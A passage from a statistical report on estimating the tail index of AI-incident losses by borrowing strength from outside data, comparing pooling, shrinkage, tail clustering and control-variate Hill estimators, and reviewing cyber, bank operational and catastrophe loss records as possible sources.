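| Weight estimated from the data | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Testing whether the tails differ before pooling works poorly. At d = 0.5, its mean squared error is 0.19, nearly as high as that of always pooling, because the test usually misses the difference. A fixed weight of 25% gives a lower error than using the target data alone for any d up to about 0.83, and cuts the error by over 40% if the tails are equal.

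The last row uses shrinkage, which pulls the target's estimate towards the source's by an amount that depends on how far apart they seem to be. It estimates d² as the squared gap between the two estimates minus the part expected from chance, and puts the result into the formula for the best weight. This limits the error that a very different source can add, but the gap is so noisy that at d = 0.5 the rule is still worse than using the target alone.

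For a single target, no rule can avoid this trade-off: in the normal approximation, any rule that beats the target's own estimate when d = 0 must do worse at some other value of d. Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can reduce total error whatever the true values are, but his result requires estimating three or more quantities together. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026), which concerns experiments and not tails, points out that such results don't apply when only one quantity is of interest. The paper proposes, among other methods, a fixed weight that applies only if a test suggests the bias is small. Combining a fixed weight with a test limits the error a bad source can add, but the analyst still has to decide how much difference is plausible.

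Choosing the amount of shrinkage by a standard formula can also fail. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) examines Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a common way to estimate mean squared error from the data. In one common type of shrinkage, minimising that estimate led to too much borrowing on average, and often did worse than estimating each group separately. The paper is about regression, but the failure comes from a noisy estimate of how much the groups differ, and that problem is at least as serious with ten losses.

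### A prior from other domains

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is believed about γ before seeing the AI losses. Since log-excesses are exponential for a Pareto tail, a convenient choice is the inverse gamma distribution. It has the same effect as adding k₀ imaginary losses with an average log-excess of γ₀, and the updated mean is

(k₀γ₀ + k₁γ̂₁) / (k₀ + k₁).

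Full pooling amounts to setting k₀ to the number of source losses. It is more defensible to base k₀ on how much γ varies between domains. If γ has standard deviation τ across domains, then k₀ = 1 + γ₀²/τ². With γ₀ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the prior counts as five losses, however many source losses there are. If the ten AI losses also give an estimate of 1, the 95% interval narrows from 0.59–2.09 to 0.61–1.64. The improvement is modest and mostly at the upper end, where it is most useful.

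τ is hard to estimate from a few domains. Even if an analyst knew the γ of three outside domains exactly, and tail indices varied normally across domains, a 95% interval for τ would run from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times it. The method also assumes that AI resembles a random draw from the chosen domains. Outside data cannot test that assumption, and a domain picked because its losses look like AI losses is not a random draw.

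With many groups, we can estimate the prior from the data. Momoki and Yoshida (2026), in *Small area estimation of dependent extreme value indices*, model ln γ in each group as a common mean plus a normally distributed random effect, which can be correlated between similar groups. They estimate the mean and the spread from all groups together. For extreme rainfall at 1,138 Japanese weather stations, the estimated standard deviation of ln γ was about 0.17. A prior that tight would carry as much information as about 35 losses, but this estimate comes from a single physical quantity measured in one country.

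In their simulations, pooling helped much more when the model included which groups were alike. They generated 1,000 groups, each with 50 losses and a γ from 0.2 to 0.7. When the model included the true pattern of similarity, the mean squared error was about 97% lower than with separate Hill estimates. Without that pattern it was only 13% lower, and 4% lower with 200 losses per group. The gain would be larger with ten losses per group, because the separate estimates would be worse. Distance on a map suggests which rainfall stations are similar, but there is no equivalent guide for AI, cyber and industrial losses.

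Momoki and Yoshida also prove that the precision of the common mean depends on the number of groups, not on the number of losses in each. So for an AI prior, losses from a new field would be more useful than another thousand from a field already included.

### Grouping domains by their tails

Another approach is to use the data to identify which domains share a tail index, and pool only those. Yoshida, Momoki and Kawano (2026), in *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso*, jointly fit a generalised Pareto distribution to each group, with a penalty proportional to the differences between the groups' tail indices. The penalty sets small differences to exactly zero, which merges the groups. It disappears for pairs whose initial estimates are far apart, so it does not pull very different tails together.

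The method sets the strength of the penalty using BIC, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of distinct tail indices. In the central example, BIC would keep two separate indices only if doing so raised twice the log-likelihood by more than ln(110), or 4.7, a higher threshold than the 3.84 used in the test for equal tail indices. Generalised Pareto estimates also have standard errors about twice those of Hill estimates at γ = 1, so the two estimates would have to differ by roughly 1.4 for BIC to keep them separate. The method works well for its intended use, with hundreds of rainfall sites, but it would merge ten AI losses with almost any source.

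Chen, Oesting and Zhou (2025), in *Clustering Tails in High Dimension*, warn that careless pooling leads to "negative transfer", where outside data make an estimate worse. Their method finds the heaviest-tailed group first:

1. Divide the observations in each series by a high-ranking observation from the same series, which removes differences in scale.
2. Combine the scaled observations from all series and find a high threshold.
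3. Put a series in the heaviest group if one of its own top-ranked values, at a rank fixed in advance, reaches that threshold.
4. Remove that group and repeat with the remaining series.

In simulations with 2,000 observations per series, averaging Hill estimates within the resulting groups substantially reduced the mean squared error. Standard k-means clustering, which groups series by their separate Hill estimates, did not help because those estimates were too noisy.

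The proof that the method finds the right groups requires many observations and a clear gap between tail indices. Specifically, p/(k*/k)^Δ must be close to zero, where p is the number of series, k* and k are the ranks used for scaling and for the threshold, and Δ is the relative gap between neighbouring tail indices. For two series of twelve losses each, the recommended settings give k* = 11 and k = 2. If the tail indices are 1.5 and 1, this expression is about 1.1. Step 3 would also compare only the second-largest scaled loss in each record with the threshold, so a single AI loss could determine whether the method groups AI with the source.

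### Sharing γ without sharing the scale of losses

Two fields can have the same tail index γ even if losses in one are typically ten times larger. Daouia and colleagues distinguish this case from the stronger one in which the extreme losses are equal. When two fields share γ and both tails approach a power law fast enough (ρ below zero), the ratio between their extreme losses converges to a constant, which is 1 if they also share the same scale.

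When only γ is shared, the analyst should take only γ from the pooled estimate and extrapolate from the AI record's own threshold and the share of AI losses above it. The source losses can then be in any unit, such as dollars, euros or people affected, because the unit cancels out of the Hill estimate.

If the source and AI losses also have the same scale, the analyst can pool the estimated extreme losses. Daouia and colleagues use a weighted geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. They do this because errors in γ multiply an extreme loss instead of adding to it. In their simulations, the geometric mean was far more accurate than an ordinary average. But a shared scale is a strong assumption. If source losses are ten times larger than AI losses at every extreme level, a 91% weight on the source makes the pooled estimate about eight times too high, even though the tail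 indices match.

Passing a test for equal scale is no more reassuring than passing the test for equal γ. When Daouia and colleagues applied their scale test to the car insurance data, it became worse at detecting differences the further they extrapolated, because uncertainty about γ dominates in the far tail. In the central example, with both fields extrapolated by a factor of 100^γ̂, the test would miss a tenfold difference in scale about two times in three. Comparing typical losses in the two fields directly would be more informative.

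The distinction also explains why an analyst should average the estimates rather than merge the losses into one list. Suppose ten AI losses exceed $10 million and 100 source losses exceed $100 million. If AI losses have γ = 1, only about one of the ten is likely to exceed $100 million. A Hill estimate from the merged list with a $100 million threshold would therefore use 100 source losses and about one AI loss.

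Merging also changes what the Hill estimator measures when the tail indices differ. Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler (2026), in *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data*, prove that if each field supplies a fixed share of the merged list, the estimate converges to the largest γ among the fields. In finite samples, the lighter tails bias it downward. In simulations with 1,000 observations from Pareto or Fréchet distributions, the error grew as the share from the heaviest tail fell from 75% to 25%. The limit is right for someone who bears losses from every field, but it is too high for AI losses alone whenever another field has the heaviest tail. Adding more data would not correct this.

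## How can a second measurement of the same events reduce the variance?

A second quantity measured for the same events, such as the number of people each incident affected, can make the estimate of γ for losses more precise. This requires plentiful data on the second quantity, and the largest losses must tend to occur in the incidents that affect the most people. Unlike pooling, this approach doesn't require a source with nearly the same tail index as AI losses.

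The analyst knows both the loss (the target) and the other quantity (the source) for n events, and only the source for m further events. The n pairs are called coupled data. For example, records of water heights, wind speeds or earthquake magnitudes may cover many more years than records of the damage (Ahmed and Einmahl, 2018, *Improved estimation of the extreme value index using related variables*).

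The extra source values show whether the n paired events are typical. If the source's tail looks lighter in the pairs than in all n + m events, the pairs probably contain too few extreme events by chance. The tail of the losses then probably looks too light as well, so the estimate of γ should go up.

### Correcting an ordinary average

The method comes from simulation, where the correlated second measurement is called a control variate. Suppose a company knows the cost of ten outages and the duration of 100, including those ten. The ten cost an average of $12 million and lasted an average of 5 hours, while the average duration of all 100 was 4 hours. The ten lasted longer than average, so their average cost is probably too high. If each extra hour adds about $2 million, the corrected average is $12 million + $2 million × (4 − 5) = $10 million.

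In general, the corrected average is

Ā + a × (B̄₊ − B̄),

where Ā and B̄ are the averages of the target and the control variate in the n pairs, and B̄₊ is the average of the control variate over all n + m events. The correction averages zero over repeated samples, so it adds no bias if a is fixed in advance. The best a is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the control variate, which is the slope of a regression line. *FAB-PPI* (2025) notes that when the slope is positive, any a between zero and twice the best value still reduces the variance.

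With the best a, the variance falls by a share equal to

(correlation)² × m/(n + m).

In the outage example, a correlation of 0.8 between cost and duration would reduce the variance by 0.64 × 0.9, or 58%. Data on more outages would raise the reduction to at most 64%.

### The adapted Hill estimator

Ahmed and Einmahl apply the same idea to the tail index:

1. Calculate the Hill estimate for the target from the k largest of the n losses. Call it γ̂_T.
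2. Calculate the Hill estimate for the source in the same n events, also with k values. Call it γ̂_S.
3. Calculate the Hill estimate for the source in all n + m events. Call it γ̂_S₊. To use the same share of the data as in step 2, take the k(n + m)/n largest values.
4. Count the events that are among the k largest for both the target and the source, and divide by k. This estimates the tail dependence, λ.
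5. Correct the target's estimate:

γ̂ = γ̂_T × [1 + λ̂ × (1 − γ̂_S/γ̂_S₊)].

In the invented record of twelve losses, the Hill estimate with k = 5 was 0.99. Suppose we also know how many people were affected in those twelve incidents and in 108 others. The estimated tail index for the number of people affected is 0.60 in the twelve incidents and 0.75 in all 120, so the estimate from the twelve is 20% too low. Four of the five largest losses are also among the five incidents that affected the most people, so the correction raises the estimate for losses by 0.8 × 20%, from 0.99 to 1.15.

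Step 4 measures the overlap at a single threshold, but λ is the limit of that overlap as the threshold rises. A strong ordinary correlation therefore does not guarantee a high λ. For two quantities with a joint normal distribution and any correlation below 1, the overlap falls to zero as the threshold rises, so λ is zero.

### The size of the reduction

Ahmed and Einmahl prove that, in large samples, the correlation between the Hill estimates for the target and the source in the same n events equals λ. The rest of the derivation follows the one for an ordinary average. Let γ_T and γ_S be the true tail indices of the target and the source, and let w = m/(n + m).

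- The gap γ̂_S₊ − γ̂_S averages zero and has variance w × γ_S²/k.
- Its covariance with γ̂_T is −w × λγ_Tγ_S/k.
- The best multiple of the gap to add is therefore λγ_T/γ_S, which step 5 estimates.
- Adding it lowers the variance by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the gap, which is w × λ²γ_T²/k.

The variance of the ordinary Hill estimate is γ_T²/k, so the relative reduction is

λ² × m/(n + m).

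If there are as many unpaired events as pairs, the reduction is at most 50%. With unlimited unpaired events, it is λ².

Neither tail index appears in this formula. In the earlier pooling example, a source with γ = 0.5 lowered the estimate for AI losses from 1 to about 0.55. The same source would not bias the adapted estimator in large samples. The correction depends on the difference between two estimates of the source's index, and that difference averages zero whatever the index is. Squaring every source value would double both source estimates and leave the correction unchanged.

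Dependence reduces the gain from pooling but increases the gain from the adapted estimator, which is zero if λ = 0 and largest if λ = 1. A record that shares many events with the AI losses is therefore a poor choice for pooling but may be a good control variate.

The source's tail may only approximate a power law, which would bias both of its Hill estimates. Using the same share of the data in steps 2 and 3 also makes the two biases equal in large samples, so they cancel.

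A second source can reduce the variance further, provided it adds information that the first one lacks. In an example from Ahmed and Einmahl with equal numbers of paired and unpaired events, one source with λ = 0.8 reduces the variance by 32%. Adding another with λ = 0.8 raises the reduction to 40% if the tail dependence between the two sources is 0.6. That is the lowest possible value, because if each source is extreme in 80% of the events with extreme losses, both must be extreme in at least 60% of them. Ahmed and Einmahl give a reduction of 46%, but they assume a tail dependence of 0.4, which is impossible here.

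### Simulations and earthquake losses

Ahmed and Einmahl tested the estimator on several joint distributions, with 10,000 repetitions for each setting. The table shows their results for one family of distributions with a single source. The figures in brackets come from the formula.

| λ | 1,000 pairs, 500 unpaired | 1,000 pairs, 1,000 unpaired | 500 pairs, 1,000 unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 9% (11%) | 15% (17%) | 22% (23%) |
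| 0.77 | 18% (20%) | 28% (30%) | 36% (39%) |
| 0.93 | 27% (29%) | 42% (43%) | 56% (57%) |

The simulated reductions are slightly smaller than the formula predicts, which Ahmed and Einmahl attribute partly to errors in estimating λ. In another family of distributions, a second source raised the largest reduction from 37% to 53%. These simulations used 50 or 100 values above the threshold, so they don't show how well the estimator works with ten.

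They also applied it to earthquake losses in 29 countries. The target was financial loss, with 330 values from 1993 to 2017. The source was the energy released, which they calculated from magnitude, and records going back to 1940 added 512 further values. Averaged over k from 40 to 60, the estimate of γ fell from 1.504 to 1.465. The estimated loss that one earthquake in 330 would exceed, or about one every 25 years, fell from $130 billion to $113 billion.

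Ahmed and Einmahl describe the lower figure as indicating less risk for insurers, but the $17 billion revision is small compared with the uncertainty. With k = 50, the standard error of the Hill estimate is about 0.21, five times the change in γ. Uncertainty in γ alone gives the extreme loss a 95% interval from about a fifth of the estimate to about five times the estimate. Nobody knows the true index, so the example can't show that the revised figure is more accurate. The formula suggests that it is more precise, with variance reduced by at most 61%, or by 15% if λ is 0.5.

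Some of the 330 losses were missing, so Ahmed and Einmahl predicted them from the number of deaths and a severity category. Predicted losses usually vary less than real ones, which can make the tail look too light. The correction from the energy data does not account for this.

### The transferred Hill estimator

Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues published a related method in November 2025. They first write the Hill estimator as a ratio of two averages over all n events. The numerator is the average log-excess, with losses below the threshold counted as zero. The denominator is the share of losses above the threshold. In the invented record, these are 4.947/12 and 5/12, so the ratio is again 0.99.

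Each average gets its own control variate from the source:

γ̂ = [Ā + a(B̄₊ − B̄)] / [C̄ + b(D̄₊ − D̄)].

Here Ā and C̄ are the averages in the numerator and denominator for the target, and B̄ and D̄ are the same averages for the source, all computed over the n pairs. B̄₊ and D̄₊ are the source's averages over all n + m events, using the same source threshold as in the pairs. If 10% of the paired source values exceed this threshold but only 8% of all source values do, the pairs contain too many extreme events. The coefficient b determines how much to adjust the denominator to correct for this.

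The analyst has to choose the coefficients a and b together, because errors in the numerator and denominator partly cancel if they move in the same direction, and correcting only one of them can remove this cancellation. *Control variates for variance reduction in ratio of means estimators* (Bocquet-Nouaille, Morio and Bobbia, 2025) gives an example in which the numerator and denominator have a correlation of 0.99. One control variate is almost perfectly correlated with both, and the other is nearly useless. Choosing each coefficient to minimise the variance of its own average raises the variance of the ratio by about 55%, while choosing them jointly reduces it by about 97%.

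#### Checking the simulated reductions

Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs and 5,000 unpaired source values from Pareto distributions, with k = 100, a target index of 0.25 and a source index of 0.5. When the estimated λ was 0.93, the variance fell by 71%, compared with 72% from the simple formula (0.93² × 5,000/6,000). When the estimated λ was 0.41, the variance fell by 12%, compared with 14% from the formula.

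The estimate of 0.41 is higher than the true limit for that distribution, about 0.36, because at any finite threshold some events are extreme in both quantities by chance. Even if the two quantities were independent, about 10% of the events in the largest tenth by one would also be in the largest tenth by the other. With λ = 0.36, the simple formula gives only 11%.

The transferred estimator can do slightly better than this because it also uses the number of source values above the threshold. The general formula in the paper has two errors. It divides by γ² instead of the Hill variance, γ²/k, which would make the predicted reduction a hundred times too small in these simulations, and it omits a factor of 2 from one term. With both errors corrected, and k a small share of n, the reduction is

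λ² × m/(n + m) × (1 + c²).

We find c by taking the target's average log-excess over the events in which both quantities are extreme, dividing it by γ_T and subtracting 1. In the weaker case c is about 0.44, which gives a reduction of 13%. In the stronger case c is close to zero and hardly changes the result.

In further simulations, the variance reduction stayed the same for target indices from 0.2 to 2 and source indices from 0.2 to 1. It was smaller but still useful when the source did not have a heavy tail.

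The method also worked with 100 pairs and k = 10, close to what an AI record might contain. With λ at about 0.86, the relative reduction was larger than with 1,000 pairs. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary estimate having a larger variance in small samples, but the formula explains it more directly. They kept the number of unpaired values at 5,000, so using fewer pairs raised m/(n + m) from 0.83 to 0.98, which raises the predicted reduction from 62% to 73%.

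#### Water levels and aircraft icing

The first practical test used two computer models of water surges. A detailed model supplied the target data, and one that needed less compute supplied the source data, including 5,000 unpaired values. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues repeated the estimate on 500 random subsamples. The estimated λ was 0.78 with 100 pairs and 0.79 with 1,000. The variance fell considerably in both cases, and by more with 100 pairs. The Hill estimates were biased in this dataset, and the correction neither increased the bias nor removed it.

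The second test used 2,500 simulations of ice forming on an aircraft wing. The target and source were the amounts of ice at two positions on the same wing, with 500 pairs, 2,000 unpaired values and k = 50. For two nearby positions, the estimated λ was 0.92, but the variance fell less than in the water surge test. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of unpaired values, but that explanation is doubtful because the share of unpaired values, m/(n + m), was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.83 in the surge test with 1,000 pairs.

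A more likely reason is that the sizes of the extremes were less closely related. The correlation between the log-excesses, counting values below the threshold as zero, was 0.72 for the ice and 0.95 for the water. In the limit, λ alone determines the correlation between the two Hill estimates, but at a practical threshold it may not. An analyst should therefore check how often the extremes coincide and whether their sizes are correlated.

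For two more distant positions on the wing, the target's tail index was about −0.48, so the amount of ice had a fixed maximum. The Hill estimator cannot return a negative number, so its estimate would still be wrong even if its variance were reduced.

#### The moment version

The moment estimator can return negative values, so Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues also applied control variates to it. This version reduced the variance by 17% for the distant wing positions. In the simulations with Pareto distributions and k = 100, it did about as well as the transferred Hill estimator.

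The moment version failed in smaller samples. For the water surges, it produced many outliers with 100 pairs and had a larger variance than the ordinary moment estimator. With 1,000 pairs, the variance fell but a new bias appeared. In the simulations with k = 10, it was so unstable that the comparison omits it. Its coefficients minimise the variance of each of its two moments separately instead of the variance of the final estimate, and the formulas contain many terms that must be estimated from few extremes. The moment version is unsuitable for ten AI losses.

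### How many extra losses is the source worth?

A Hill estimate from k losses has variance γ²/k, so we can express a reduction in variance as a larger number of losses. The effective number of tail losses is

k / [1 − λ² × m/(n + m)].

The table uses 100 pairs, ten losses above the threshold and 5,000 unpaired source values.

| λ | Reduction in variance | Effective tail losses | Standard error, share of γ |
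|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 19 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 27 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 49 | 14% |

The reduction in variance is small unless the dependence is strong. At λ = 0.3, 5,000 source values reduce the variance about as much as one additional large AI loss would. Doubling the effective number of losses requires a λ of at least 0.71.

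Unpaired source values add little after the first few hundred. At λ = 0.8, the effective number of losses is about 15 with 100 unpaired values, 24 with 900, 27 with 5,000 and 28 with an unlimited number. A source with stronger tail dependence is therefore more useful than a longer record from a source with weaker dependence.

In the earlier example with a threshold of $10 million and an estimate of γ = 1, the 95% interval for the one-in-a-thousand loss ran from about $150 million to $150 billion. It would narrow to about $260 million to $11 billion with 27 effective losses, or to about $160 million to $100 billion with 11. These intervals assume that the analyst knows λ and that the corrected estimate behaves like a Hill estimate from 27 or 11 losses.

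An analyst who only needs a risk measure may not have to estimate γ first. *Variance-reduced risk inference in semi-supervised settings* (2026) uses a longer auxiliary record to improve estimates of Value-at-Risk (the loss exceeded with a given probability) and Expected Shortfall (the average of the losses beyond that level). The method, which the paper applies to hurricane losses, does not require modeling how the two records depend on each other. However, Expected Shortfall, like the mean, is infinite if γ is 1 or more.

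### The Hill estimator's bias remains

The source data reduce random error in the target's estimate, but not the bias from including losses that don't follow a power law. Suppose this bias is 20% of γ with k = 10. A nominal 95% interval from the ordinary estimate would contain the true γ about 90% of the time. If the analyst uses a source with λ = 0.8 and narrows the interval accordingly, the estimate would be more accurate on average, but the interval would contain the true γ only about 82% of the time.

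A lower variance also makes the best k smaller, because using fewer losses reduces the bias and now adds less variance than before. In the earlier example with 100 losses, ρ = −1 and β = 1, the best k was about 27. With λ = 0.8 and 5,000 unpaired source values, it is about 20. Using a k chosen for the ordinary Hill estimator therefore loses some of the possible improvement.

### Estimating the correction from few pairs

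Control variates are guaranteed not to increase the variance if the analyst knows the best coefficients. In practice, the analyst estimates the coefficients from the same few extreme values used for the tail estimate. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) points out that estimated coefficients are correlated with the control variates, which introduces a bias. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues saw a slight bias of this kind in their simulations and considered it usually negligible.

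Besides the Hill estimates themselves, the adapted Hill estimator needs only an estimate of λ, and moderate errors in that estimate have little effect on the variance reduction. With 100 pairs and 5,000 unpaired values, using 0.6 when the true λ is 0.8 lowers the reduction from 63% to 59%. Greatly overestimating a weak dependence can increase the variance. Using 0.7 when the true λ is 0.3 raises it by about 7%, because the coefficient is more than twice the optimal value.

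The transferred Hill estimator calculates two coefficients from several variances and covariances. As a rough guide, if we treat the ten extremes as ten pairs from a normal distribution, estimating two coefficients multiplies the remaining variance by 8/6, so the method helps only if λ is above about 0.5. With ten large losses and moderate dependence, the adapted version is probably safer, although nobody appears to have compared the two directly in samples that small.

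Adding more sources makes this problem worse. *CV4Quantum* (2025), which uses control variates to reduce errors in quantum computing, warns that adding a control can lower the variance in theory but worsen the estimate in practice, because more coefficients have to be estimated from the same finite dataset.

An analyst with few pairs also can't tell how much the correction has helped. If five of the ten largest losses are among the ten largest source values, the estimate of λ is 0.5, but a simple 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81. The estimated effective number of losses is 13, but it could be anywhere from about 10 to 28.

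### Losses that become known selectively

All these results assume that the n pairs are a random sample of all the events, so the two source estimates differ only by chance. If losses become known mainly for large or litigated incidents, the estimates also differ systematically, and more source data will not remove that difference. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this assumption, that data are missing completely at random, a serious limitation of most methods for partly paired data.

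The correction can still help if the same selection makes both tails look heavier. Suppose the target and source each have a true index of 1, and a loss is 1.5 times as likely to become public when the incident affects ten times as many people. The source's index in the pairs is then about 1.21, as in the earlier calculation for press coverage. If the target's index is also inflated to 1.21, the correction lowers it to about 1.01 at λ = 0.8, but only to 1.14 at λ = 0.3.

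The correction can also offset some of the downward bias from confidential settlements. If the number of people affected is public even when the loss is confidential, the tail of the people-affected counts looks lighter among events where both figures are known than in the full record, so the correction raises the estimate for losses.

However, selection can affect one tail more than the other. Suppose that losses become known only through lawsuits, and that the number of people affected has an index of 1.2 in litigated incidents but 1 in all incidents. If losses have the same tail in both groups, the estimate of their index needs no correction, but the method would still lower it by about 16% at λ = 0.8. This would understate the chance of an extreme loss, and the narrower interval would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

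A similar error can occur if the unpaired events come from an earlier period. Physical processes may keep the distribution of earthquake energy fairly stable over decades, but the number of people an AI incident affects may be distributed differently after a product gains hundreds of millions of users. The adapted estimator would treat that change as sampling error.

An analyst can look for selection by comparing the source's values in paired and unpaired events, using all the values instead of only the extremes. For example, if the pairs were representative, about 50 of 100 would lie above the overall median, with a standard deviation of about 5. Finding 70 above it would be strong evidence of selection. An analyst who instead compared tail indices estimated from ten extremes would often miss it.

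Testa and colleagues develop methods for a weaker condition, in which the chance that an outcome is missing may depend on quantities recorded for every event, but not on the outcome once those quantities are held equal. An analyst could then give more weight to the kinds of incident whose losses rarely become public. But confidential settlements probably violate this condition too, because when two incidents affect the same number of people, the larger loss may be more likely to stay secret. An analyst cannot estimate the strength of that effect from the source data, so correcting for it would require settlement records or an explicit assumption about them.

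## Which outside data could inform AI losses?

An outside dataset could serve as a control variate only if it covers the same events as the AI losses, and it could be pooled with them only if there is evidence that its tail matches theirs.

No tail estimate for AI losses has been published, so there is no direct evidence that their tail matches that of losses in another field. The argument for using another field's data has to rest on similar causes of loss and on consistent tail estimates within that field.

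### Cyber losses

Cyber incidents are the most obvious candidate for pooling because, like AI incidents, they arise from software, spread through shared suppliers and lead to lawsuits. Eling and colleagues estimated tail indices from two commercial databases. Advisen, a mostly American database compiled from public records, had 5,789 incidents since 2001 with a known financial loss. The SAS database covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, and a text search found 2,123 cyber events in it. The researchers separated malicious incidents, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosure.

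They chose the number of large losses, k, in two ways: with Peter Hall's bootstrap, and by minimising an estimate of the large-sample mean squared error. The table shows their Hill estimates converted to γ, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Losses | Bootstrap: k | Bootstrap: γ | Minimum error: k | Minimum error: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious cyber | 87 | 1.19 (0.98–1.49) | 156 | 1.32 (1.14–1.56) |
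| Advisen, negligent cyber | 34 | 1.82 (1.35–2.70) | 61 | 2.22 (1.79–3.03) |
| SAS, malicious cyber | 67 | 1.16 (0.93–1.52) | 136 | 1.43 (1.22–1.72) |
| SAS, negligent cyber | 43 | 0.89 (0.68–1.27) | 27 | 0.94 (0.68–1.52) |
| SAS, malicious non-cyber | 127 | 1.02 (0.87–1.23) | 192 | 1.12 (0.98–1.30) |
| SAS, negligent non-cyber | 353 | 0.88 (0.80–0.99) | 1,179 | 1.18 (1.11–1.25) |

Six of the eight cyber estimates imply an infinite mean, but only four of the intervals rule out a finite one. Eling and colleagues prefer to regress log rank on log size, because the Hill estimator made tails look too heavy in their simulations. With that regression and the bootstrap thresholds, the four cyber estimates are 1.11, 1.56, 1.03 and 0.87, and only the interval for negligent incidents in Advisen rules out a finite mean.

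The two databases disagree most about negligent incidents. With bootstrap thresholds, γ is 1.82 in Advisen and 0.89 in SAS, a gap of about three standard errors on a log scale. Eling and colleagues note that Advisen contains more accidental disclosures, which tend to cost less. The estimates also describe different parts of the tail. Based on the datasets' quartiles, the Advisen threshold is somewhere above $0.6 million and the SAS threshold above $16 million. For AI losses above $10 million, an analyst would have more reason to use the SAS figure, although it comes from only 43 losses.

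The French police complaints that Dacorogna and colleagues studied give lower values. For losses above about €10,000, their Hill estimate is 0.962, with a published 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.37. This interval looks about ten times too wide. About 2,070 of the 60,985 losses (3.4%) exceed the threshold, so the standard formula gives a margin of 0.04 and an interval of about 0.92 to 1.00.

The difference matters because the researchers' own model gives 0.81 for the same tail, which is within the published interval, as they point out, but well outside the narrower one. Both methods fit an exact Pareto tail above the threshold. The Hill estimator maximises the likelihood, while the model minimises the distance between the fitted and observed distributions. The two should nearly agree on about 2,000 losses from a true Pareto tail, so the tail above €10,000 is probably not exactly Pareto. The estimate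 of 0.61 from the 557 largest losses is consistent with this.

The French losses are also small, with about 98% below €40,000, and they come from individuals and companies in rural and suburban areas. They might resemble what people lose to scams that use AI-generated voices, but they are less likely to resemble a software company's liability for a faulty model.

Peters and colleagues warn that reported cyber losses of $1 billion or more in Advisen are often rounded, and that companies may never pay the full amount. They used trimmed Hill estimators to reduce the influence of these losses, but in the five industries with the most incidents, the estimates still varied with the settings. Some of the paper's other estimates are unsuitable for modeling the tail of AI losses. One fit for finance and insurance has a γ of about 9.4, but its threshold is $10, the smallest loss in the sample, so it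 describes losses of every size rather than the tail.

The cyber record is large enough to test for some kinds of selection. Eling and colleagues compared incidents in the six months before and after each US state began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. If companies had been hiding certain kinds of incidents, the typical loss or the size of the affected company should have changed. Most tests found no significant change, but they covered only incidents involving personal data, in states with at least ten incidents in each period. Disclosure laws also do not reveal the amounts paid in confidential settlements.

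Estimates of γ for cyber losses range from about 0.6 to 2.2, depending on the data and method. In the earlier example, pooling helped only if the source's γ was between 0.67 and 1.33. Cyber losses are therefore better suited to a weak prior than to full pooling, and the analyst should choose the type of incident and the size of loss before looking at the estimates.

### Bank operational losses

Banks record operational losses, which come from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and processing errors. Many AI failures at a bank would fall into these categories. Chen and colleagues, in their work on risk exchange, cite a 2004 study of more than 40,000 such losses in eight business lines. Its estimates of γ ranged from 0.83 to 1.43. Six of the eight were above 1, but only two significantly so.

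More data does not remove the dependence on k. In the last row of the table above, which covers operational losses at banks and other companies, Eling and colleagues used the same 12,551 negligent losses for each estimate. The interval is entirely below 1 with the 353 largest losses and entirely above 1 with the 1,179 largest, so an analyst could conclude with apparent confidence either that the mean is finite or that it is infinite.

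McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, compared large US banks' investment in AI with their later operational losses. They used confidential reports that 36 bank holding companies submitted to the Federal Reserve, covering 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 from 2010 to 2018. They measured each bank's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills, according to a large database of résumés, and adjusted for the bank's size, growth, profitability and other characteristics.

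A bank with an AI share one standard deviation higher had 24% higher quarterly losses relative to its assets. It also had 22% to 30% more losses that were severe, meaning above the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile relative to assets. External fraud, disputes with clients and system failures accounted for most of the increase in total losses, and banks with stronger risk management had a smaller increase.

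To test whether AI investment caused the losses, McLemore and Mihov predicted growth in banks' AI staff from how much they had hired from universities strong in AI research before companies wanted AI graduates. This predicted growth was also associated with higher losses. In a separate analysis, losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff, but the increase did not last, which suggests problems with introducing new systems.

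The number of severe losses can rise without a change in γ. If γ rose too, the increase would be larger at higher thresholds. Even if the 22% applies to the 90th percentile and the 30% to the 99th, a 3% rise in γ would be enough to explain the difference if the tail is Pareto. The study is good evidence that AI investment was associated with more frequent severe losses, but it provides little evidence on whether the tail became heavier.

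These records cannot currently provide a list of AI losses. Each entry has an amount, a date and a category, but McLemore and Mihov do not describe a field for AI involvement. They observe AI use only by bank and year, so they cannot tell whether AI caused a particular loss. The data also end in 2018, before banks used chatbots and agents based on large language models.

A regulator could fix the first problem by adding such a field. If one in a thousand of the 259,408 losses had involved AI, the field would have identified about 260, and the largest tenth would give 26 losses for a Hill estimate. Banks would need a clear definition of AI. In 2012 a faulty trading algorithm cost Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour, and whether that was an AI loss depends on the definition. The banks' reports would probably be more complete than public records, which, as McLemore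 and Mihov note, omit many large operational losses.

### Natural catastrophes and other domains

Chen and colleagues also list published tail indices from other fields. The table converts them to γ.

| Losses | γ |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.67 to 1.67 |
| Windstorms | about 1.4 |
| Nuclear accidents | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Bank operational losses | 0.83 to 1.43 |
| Cyber incidents | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Some fire losses | about 1 |
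| Major damage insurance, Swiss regulator's default | 0.5 to 1 |

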